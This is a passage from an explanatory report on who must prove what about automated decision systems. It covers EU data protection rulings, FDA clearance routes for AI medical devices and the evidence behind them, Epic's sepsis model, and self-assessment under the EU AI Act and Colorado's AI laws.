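### When a score is the decision

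A second way around Article 22 is for one company to calculate a score and another to act on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the decision was the bank's. The bank did not know the method, so it could not have explained the score.

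In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the company that has the information, and Judge Lin's agency ruling could similarly put legal duties on Workday.

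The Court did not define how strongly the lender must rely on the score. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants who score below some threshold is an easy case, but one that refuses 60% is not. An applicant who knows only about her own refusal cannot work out that percentage, so her claim depends largely on whether the national court orders the bank or the agency to disclose it.

### What the company has to explain

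Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, since she could not understand it.

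The Court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court instead let the defence's own experts inspect the code under a protective order. A European claimant may never see the secret material, but an independent official can examine it without her first having to explain why she needs it.

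### Looser rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant decisions automatically on almost any lawful basis, without fitting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 5(2) still requires a British lender to be able to show that it provides the safeguards, but the lender no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract.

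In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception risks having to prove that human staff could not reasonably have handled the applications. The amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not alter Article 22 of the GDPR.

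### What an explanation can prove

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant scores 580. Each €100 of monthly income adds 10 points, and a recorded late payment takes away 40. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. If the lender recorded her income as €2,100 but her payslips show €2,400, she can prove that the refusal rested on a mistake. If the recorded income is correct, the explanation seems to leave her with nothing to dispute.

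But she would also have passed without the late payment, which the lender may have recorded by mistake. An explanation that mentions only her income is true but hides the error she could have proved. The lender chooses which changes to describe, so a useful explanation has to cover every factor that could have reversed the result. With a complex model, there may be thousands of combinations of changes that would do so, and somebody has to choose which to include.

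Even a complete explanation would not give a rejected applicant the model's error rate or proof that the model refuses women more often than men. Both depend on other applicants' results, and Article 15 of the GDPR gives applicants access only to information about themselves. American lenders must also give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, but those reasons don't include other applicants' results either.

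Applicants could pool their explanations. If 200 people refused by the same lender find that the model marked them all down for gaps in employment, they have identified a specific practice, which is part of what the American first step requires. They would still have no data on the people the lender accepted, so they could not calculate a selection rate without the lender's records.

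## Medical devices that must be proved before sale

American law requires the developer of a medical device to submit evidence of its performance to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and the FDA can refuse permission to sell. With some exceptions, software counts as a device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In practice the burden of proof is usually much lighter than this suggests, because nearly every AI device is allowed on the market based on a comparison with an older one.

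### Three routes to the market

Any type of device that was not on sale in May 1976, when Congress set up the system, starts in the highest risk class and, unless an easier route is open, needs premarket approval. The developer must provide scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that gives the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA weighs the probable benefit against the probable harm and must refuse approval if the evidence falls short, so the device stays off the market by default.

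The De Novo route is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The developer must show that controls short of full approval can give the same reasonable assurance. General controls, such as the duty to report serious injuries, apply to all devices. Special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device, may require particular tests or warnings. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category, and later devices in that category must meet the same special controls.

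Most developers use 510(k) clearance. The developer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the developer must show with data, sometimes from patients, that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. If the developer fails to show equivalence, its device goes back to the highest risk class, though the developer can then try the De Novo route.

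The developer has the burden of persuasion on all these routes, but it must prove different things. For approval, it must prove that the device works, and for clearance, that the device works as well as another device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts how often developers of AI devices had used each route by June 2026. The review times below come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers AI devices up to 2024.

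| | Premarket approval | De Novo | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of device | High risk | New, with low to moderate risk | Similar to one already on sale |
| What the FDA must find | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The same assurance, given general and special controls | Substantial equivalence to the predicate |
| AI authorisations | 21 (1.3%) | 40 (2.5%) | 1,553 (96.2%) |
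| Median review time | 349 days | 264 days | 134 days |

The total of 1,614 includes successive versions of the same product, and Alshahrani estimates that it represents 1,195 separate devices. Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to a record 335 in 2025.

A single De Novo decision can lead to the clearance of many products. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. By June 2026 it had cleared 85 more products in the same category, from 27 groups of companies. Alshahrani cites research showing that many AI devices trace their predicates back to devices that contained no AI, so nobody had tested those older devices for the typical weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor results on a new population.

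Small losses of accuracy can add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the original device catches 90% of strokes, and a reviewer treats a new one as equivalent if it is at most two percentage points worse, because a modest study could hardly detect the difference. After five generations, the newest device might catch only 80%, even though each developer proved equivalence to the previous device. The FDA can prevent this by writing a minimum accuracy into the special controls or asking for a comparison with the original.

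### The evidence behind the authorisations

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Another 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for 180. Most of the studies were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the device on stored cases, and only 2% involved randomised trials, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

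Evidence that AI devices improve patient outcomes is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Three trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

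These figures probably understate the evidence. The search relied on product names and on trial numbers in FDA documents, so it would miss a study published under another name. The FDA also sees test data that developers never publish. About a quarter of the entries on its list are scanners and other imaging systems, in which AI may only reduce noise in the picture, and few people would demand a trial measuring deaths for that use. The shortage of outcome evidence matters more for software that influences whom doctors treat, because an accurate alert does not help the patient if it arrives too late or nobody acts on it.

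Recalls provide some evidence of what happens after authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that developers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, specialty and clearance period.

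Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%), but the link was weak once they accounted for other features of the devices. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. A company recalls a product only after somebody notices a fault, and software that misses one tumour in ten does not look broken to the radiologist using it.

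### Changing a device after clearance

A developer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again. For AI, this could mean a new application every time the developer retrains a model on recent data. Since 2022, the law has let developers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

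The plan describes the changes the developer intends to make, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the developer of a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it each year. The plan could require a test on 2,000 new images from hospitals that contributed no training data, and allow release only if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity above 85%. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan cannot cover changing the program to look for tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

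With such a plan, the FDA approves the test in advance and the developer judges the result, so the arrangement depends on the developer using fresh test data each time. To guard against gradual decline, the law lets later developers use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under a plan. Alshahrani found only two product names on the FDA's list that mentioned a plan, but developers have little reason to put this in the name, so it is hard to tell how common the plans are.

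### Decision support that needs no clearance

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Its developer does not have to prove anything to the FDA. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
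2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program that uses a patient's records and published guidelines to list asthma treatments can meet all four conditions. One that reads a chest scan fails the first, even if its output includes a clear explanation of the result, and one that advises patients directly fails the third.

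The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute and was holding back useful tools. The FDA rejected a formal petition against the guidance in January 2025. A year later it loosened some of the positions it had defended, according to National Law Review.

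Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still require proof before sale if the same program predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the line between 24 hours and an unspecified future is unclear.

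Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that the FDA has only promised not to act against this software, without declaring it exempt, and can withdraw that promise more easily than Congress can change a statute. The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. They agree that the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

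A developer can sometimes keep its software outside the device rules, and so avoid having to prove it to the FDA, by explaining it to doctors. The FDA recommends that developers describe their method, their data and the results of their validation studies in plain language. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It remains a device because its developer doesn't tell doctors which inputs it uses or whether the test data were separate from the training data.

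But an explanation of one recommendation does not include the program's error rate. For that, the doctor has to rely on the developer's description of its validation studies, and the FDA checks that description only if it chooses to.

The FDA loosened its policy on wellness products on the same day. It had earlier told WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, that estimating blood pressure was inherently a medical purpose. Under the new policy, a wearable may display such estimates if its maker sells it only for wellness and meets several other conditions. The same sensor needs clearance if the maker sells it for diagnosing high blood pressure, so the need for clearance depends partly on what the maker claims.

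Language models make intended use harder to define, because one model can answer almost any medical question. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to test and monitor devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Sepsis alarms with and without authorisation

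Sepsis is a reaction to infection that kills about 250,000 people a year in the United States. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, so hospitals want software that spots it early. The FDA's 2022 guidance classed an alarm that detects sepsis from patient records as a device, and its current guidance does too. Epic, which sells the record systems that many American hospitals use, nevertheless supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of them without FDA clearance.

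In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin flip would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Of every 1,000 patients, about 66 had sepsis. The model raised alerts for 180, including only 22 of the 66 with sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false.

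According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to help doctors. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because it used a different definition of sepsis. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a doctor had begun treatment, since an alert is no use by then. An FDA reviewer could have asked how Epic defined sepsis and when the alerts arrived before the model was sold. Instead, hospitals found out from a journal article after they had installed it.

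Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. But results varied considerably between health systems and most alerts were still false, so the study advises hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

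A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found that several of Epic's models performed worse in outside studies than Epic had reported. According to Vaidya, Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. The reply is fair, but it leaves each hospital to prove that the models work, and small hospitals may not have enough sepsis cases for a useful test.

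The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from Prenosis, received authorisation through the De Novo route in April 2024. It combines blood markers with other patient data to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* describes a study that enrolled adults with suspected infections at five American institutions between 2017 and 2022. Researchers developed the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 393 others and on a separate external group of 698, in which the area under the curve was 0.81.

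Epic's second version therefore scored higher than the authorised tool, in a far larger study. The scores are not directly comparable, because ImmunoScore's patients all had suspected infections, and telling sepsis from other infections is harder than telling it from a broken leg. The clearer difference is that Prenosis had to test its product on a defined group of patients before selling it, whereas independent evidence on Epic's second version appeared more than three years after its release and could easily have been unfavourable again.

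The ImmunoScore decision created a category of sepsis software that later developers can use as a predicate. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from Bayesian Health through the 510(k) route. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the company calls the tool the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a doctor suspects it. According to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026), clearance also opens the way to Medicare payments. This gives developers a reason to seek clearance even when competitors sell without it.

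Epic's alarm shows how much the system depends on enforcement. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a developer decides, at least initially, whether its software is a device. If the FDA disagreed and took the developer to court, the government would have to prove that the software was a device. Until then, a developer that applies for clearance bears a burden of proof that a competitor can effectively avoid by not applying.

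### Does the burden delay useful tools?

The argument for lighter regulation is strong for a disease like sepsis, because delaying treatment lowers survival. CIDRAP puts the drop at up to 8% for each hour of delay, although other estimates are about half that. Suppose a tool would prevent 1% of American sepsis deaths, or 2,500 a year, if every hospital used it. About 920 preventable deaths would then occur during a 134-day review, and about 1,800 during a 264-day review. The actual numbers would be lower, because hospitals take time to install new software, but they would not be zero. Commissioner Makary presented the 2026 guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

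Gathering the evidence usually takes longer than the review. The ImmunoScore study enrolled patients for more than five years, and Bayesian Health's founder said that the work behind its clearance had taken over a decade, according to MedTech Dive. Not all of that time is a cost of regulation, since a company needs data to build a good model in the first place. A small company may still run out of money before it finishes, and then patients never get the tool at all. (Studies of how device rules affect innovation belong with the later comparison of incentives.)

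The calculation of lives lost is valid only if the tool works, which the evidence is supposed to establish. Epic's first model caught a third of sepsis cases, and for every 1,000 patients it sent staff to about 158 who did not have sepsis. Hospitals would have lost little by waiting for a better one. False alarms take nurses away from other patients, and staff who receive many of them learn to ignore the real ones. An early sale also doesn't guarantee early evidence, because a developer whose product is selling well has less reason to pay for a study that might embarrass it.

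Lee and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, granting clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies confirming data by a deadline. Patients would get the tool sooner, and the burden of proof would stay with the developer. However, the FDA would have to withdraw products that hospitals had come to depend on, and if it found this difficult, it might extend the deadlines.

### When approval bars a lawsuit

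A developer that has obtained premarket approval is also protected from many claims by injured patients. The 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a state-law verdict against the manufacturer would amount to an additional requirement, because the FDA had approved that particular device after reviewing its safety. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

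The Court had ruled the other way on clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), after Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. It let her claims go ahead because the FDA had cleared the pacemaker as equivalent to older ones, which did not establish that it was safe. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

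De Novo devices fall somewhere in between, because special controls are federal requirements for a particular type of device. In 1997 a federal appeals court barred a claim that a tampon maker should have given stronger warnings, because the company had followed the FDA's specific rule on tampon warnings. A sepsis tool with an FDA-mandated warning might have a similar defence, but only against claims about the warning.

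Developers' legal protection from injury claims roughly matches the amount of proof required before sale. Only 21 of the 1,614 AI authorisations were premarket approvals, so most patients who blame an AI device for an injury can sue its developer, though they must prove their case. Where the bar on lawsuits does apply, it is harsh. Suppose a device is approved after a trial with few older participants, and hospitals later discover that it often misses cancers in people over 80. An injured 85-year-old could have excellent evidence of this weakness and still lose if the developer had followed the approved design and reported problems as the FDA required.

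### Notified bodies in Europe

In the European Union, the developer presents its evidence to a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The developer chooses and pays this body. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, the developer must use clinical data to demonstrate safety, performance and an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. The notified body then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. For moderate-risk devices, it checks the technical files of only a sample of products.

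A European developer can also rely on data about an equivalent device, but it must show that the two devices match technically, biologically and clinically, and that it has sufficient access to the other device's data. Competitors rarely provide that access, so the chain of 85 stroke products from 27 groups of companies would have been much harder to build in Europe.

European law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs certification from a notified body, so the heart-risk program that the FDA now leaves alone would normally need a certificate in Europe. Older programs that entered the market under laxer rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their developers applied for certification in time and do not change them significantly. An AI developer that significantly changes its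 model to improve it would therefore lose the old permission.

The review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that the Medical Device Regulation doesn't specify how to run studies of AI devices, and that clinical validation is slow and expensive. Outsiders have struggled to see what evidence supports a European certificate because the EU has had no full equivalent of the FDA's public summaries. In May 2026 the EU made it compulsory to use most of Eudamed, its database of devices and certificates, but not the parts for clinical studies and incident reports.

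In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and some software would move to a lower risk class. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree to the changes. Developers of software in the lowest class declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, without needing a notified body.

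## Laws that require companies to assess their own systems

The developers of most systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk certify their own products, as the makers of Europe's lowest-risk medical software do. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The developer must gather evidence before selling the system, but usually no outsider examines that evidence unless someone later has a reason to ask for it. Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it had applied.

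### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to sell a program that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The company's duties appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes included.

The company first has to decide whether its program is high-risk. The Act lists uses that normally are, including recruitment. A developer can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that removes duplicate applications might qualify. A program that profiles people, such as by scoring applicants on their likely performance, never qualifies. A developer that claims the exemption makes this judgement itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU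 database. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by February 2026 but were still in draft that summer, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Since its program is high-risk, the Lyon company must then:

1. identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether what remains is acceptable
2. train and test the program on data that represents the people it will score, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination
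3. test it against measures and thresholds that the company has set in advance
4. write technical documentation demonstrating that the program meets the requirements, and make the program keep automatic logs
5. tell employers how accurate the program is and what could make it less accurate
6. design it so that a person can understand its limits, notice when she is relying on it too much, and overrule a score
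7. check its own compliance (the conformity assessment), sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the program

The second step needs data on the groups concerned, but the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Act lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider version of this permission among the July changes. Missing ages leave a gap in the applicants' evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*, whereas under the AI Act the gap is in the developer's evidence if it has never tested for age bias.

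The employer that buys the program has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the scores, tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Someone who first suspects a pattern a year later may find that the logs have been deleted. Most private employers don't have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights. That duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance.

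An employer can also legally become the developer. A small firm that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, and if so, the firm takes on all the developer's duties. If the chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out turning it into a high-risk system, the maker does not have to hand over its documentation, and the firm would have to prove things about a model it cannot examine.

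### When an outsider has to check

The Lyon company carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outsider takes part. Developers of biometric systems such as face recognition can do the same only if they have fully applied official standards. Otherwise a notified body, the kind of organisation that certifies medical devices in Europe, must examine the system. When AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, that check also covers the AI Act's requirements. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

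European standards organisations write the official standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, and these take legal effect when the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that meets a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that doubts the system then has to show why it falls short, whereas a developer that used its own method has to justify that method.

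If no standard exists and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, a face-recognition developer must have a notified body assess its system. The Lyon company just applies the Act's general requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy", and decides for itself what level is appropriate and whether its system has reached it.

The Act requires the company to fix its threshold before testing but sets neither the threshold nor the size of the test, so a program that should fail can pass a small test by chance. Suppose the company decides that its program passes if it shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The program actually shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women, a ratio of 0.73, so it should fail. If the company tests it on 100 men and 100 women, it will still pass a little over a third of the time. With 1,000 of each it would pass about 13% of the time, and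 with 5,000 of each, less than 1%.

A good harmonised standard could set both. A standard that only told developers to choose a suitable test and record the result would help much less, although a developer who followed it would enjoy the same presumption for the requirements it covered. It therefore matters a great deal who writes the standards. The Act asks for balanced representation and lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards do too little for fundamental rights.

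A narrower presumption rewards testing more directly. The Act requires developers to account for the setting where customers will use a system, and presumes that they have done so if they trained and tested it on data from that kind of setting. A developer that tested its hiring program only on applicants for office jobs in Paris could not rely on this presumption when selling it to farms in Andalusia.

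These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One of the Commission's main reasons for the delay was that the standards were late. Most systems already on sale by those dates will have to comply only if their developers significantly change the design, so the Lyon company has a reason to launch early and then change its program as little as possible.

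### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, and check annually that the system was not discriminating.

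Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, and he would have had to prove that a company had failed to use reasonable care. A company that had complied with its duties under the act would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The drafting was circular, because the section a company had to comply with to gain the presumption also required reasonable care. A court would probably have read the condition as referring to the section's specific duties. The act also did not specify how much evidence the attorney general would need to overcome the presumption.

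The Colorado General Assembly made the company carry the burden on two other points. A company that claimed an exemption had to show that it qualified. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and that it followed a recognised risk framework such as NIST's. Both the presumption and this defence applied only when the attorney general sued, not when a rejected applicant brought an ordinary discrimination claim.

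A company received the presumption for carrying out a process, whatever the results. An impact assessment had to include "any metrics" that the deployer used to evaluate the system, so a deployer that had measured nothing could leave that part empty. The annual check for discrimination would have been hard to do without figures, but the act did not specify how to do it.

### Why it never applied

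Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI developer xAI then challenged it in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

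Businesses objected mainly to the broad duties to manage risk and assess impact, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, also count risk programmes and annual assessments among the act's most burdensome requirements. The objection has some force when 500 employers use the same hiring software and each has to write its own assessment. But the 2024 act reduced the duplication by making developers supply the information deployers needed. Employers may also get different results from the same software when they use it on different applicants with different settings.

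Other critics thought the act too weak. According to a paper on the New Mexico Legislature's website, they said the act relied too heavily on companies assessing themselves, needed stronger enforcement, and let companies hide evidence of discrimination by calling it a trade secret. The paper also quotes praise of the governor for signing the act.

President Trump attacked Colorado's act from the opposite side in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The ban covered only unlawful effects, however, so employers could still have defended a test as job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel's concern that companies will adjust their results to avoid a lawsuit still applies.

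### Notice instead of assessment

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warn that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The two acts differ on nearly every point that matters for proof:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Inform people and keep records |
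| Systems covered | Those that assist a decision and could alter it | Those that affect the outcome and are more than a minor factor |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, data, limitations, and how they tested for performance and discrimination | Uses, data, known limitations and instructions |
| Deployer's own assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The system's role, within 30 days, and further details on request |
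| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Benefit of complying | Presumption of reasonable care | No presumption, and no defence under other laws |

Under the 2026 act, the attorney general has to prove that a company failed to give a notice, keep a record or answer a request, but nobody has to prove that the system is accurate or fair. In most cases the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, a rule that expires in 2030. The company must keep records for three years to show that it complied.

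Suppose the Lyon program gives a nurse in Denver 41 points because it missed her licence. She can have the record corrected. But if her score is low because the program marks down career breaks, her record has no error to correct. The 2024 act would have required the employer to tell her that the break was the reason, but the statute doesn't clearly do so. She can ask for a human reviewer, who must look at the primary evidence, must not simply defer to the score, and must have enough information to understand the main factors behind it. The reviewer may therefore learn that the break lowered her score even if she doesn't.

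The employer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it receives 10,000 applications for 50 jobs and one in ten rejected applicants asks for a review, the 995 reviews would take about 330 hours at 20 minutes each, or eight weeks of one person's work. An employer could plausibly call that unreasonable, in which case its most automated decisions would get the least review. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules that clarify the duty.

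The new act is better for applicants in one respect, because the employer must name the system, its version and its developer on request, as far as the developer has supplied this information. People who know that the same product rejected them can pool their evidence. Applicants who suspected that Workday's software had rejected them had no right to this information.

Discrimination claims continue under Colorado's existing law, with the same burdens of proof. If a system materially influenced the decision, the 2026 act divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their shares of it. The act also generally voids contracts in which one of them promises to cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Each company therefore has a reason to produce evidence against the other, which could help a claimant who has little evidence of her own.

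Some systems are exempt from these duties. The 2026 act excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision, and the EU's list of high-risk uses does not include financial fraud detection. Neither law would have required a bank like Kroo to assess the system that stopped Mr H's payment or to tell him anything about it.

### Who reads the assessment

The Lyon company must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and national authorities can demand to see it and the data used for training and testing. They can inspect the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents through these authorities and ask them to organise tests. If a company builds its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office replaces the national authority.

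A nurse in the same position in Lyon can read the tool's entry in the public database. She can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in its decision, a right that overlaps with her rights under the GDPR. But she has no right to see the file. Colorado's 2024 act likewise kept impact assessments out of public records, though the attorney general could demand them. A company with fewer than 50 employees could skip its own assessment if, among other conditions, it made the developer's assessment available to consumers. An applicant to a small firm might therefore have read an assessment that a larger employer could have kept private.

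A company's own assessment is weak evidence that its system works, because the company chooses the test, the cases and the results to report. It is much better evidence against the company. Suppose the Lyon file states that the program shortlists women at 90% of the men's rate, and logs from three employers show 70%. An authority can compare the two figures without knowing how the program works. Epic's sepsis model drew criticism in a similar way, because Epic had published figures that outsiders could test. A vague assessment can't be checked like this, so the value of requiring assessments depends on whether the rules force companies to state numbers.

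If the figures turn out to be wrong, the company must immediately correct the program, disable it, or take it off the market. An authority with sufficient reason to think a program poses a risk must evaluate it, and the company must then produce evidence that the program complies. If the authority finds that it does not comply, the authority can give the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the program. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The program stays on sale until an authority acts, unlike an American medical device, which cannot be sold until the FDA is satisfied.

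None of this compensates the applicants whom the program wrongly rejected. They have to sue under other laws, where a breach of safety rules may help them prove that the product was defective.

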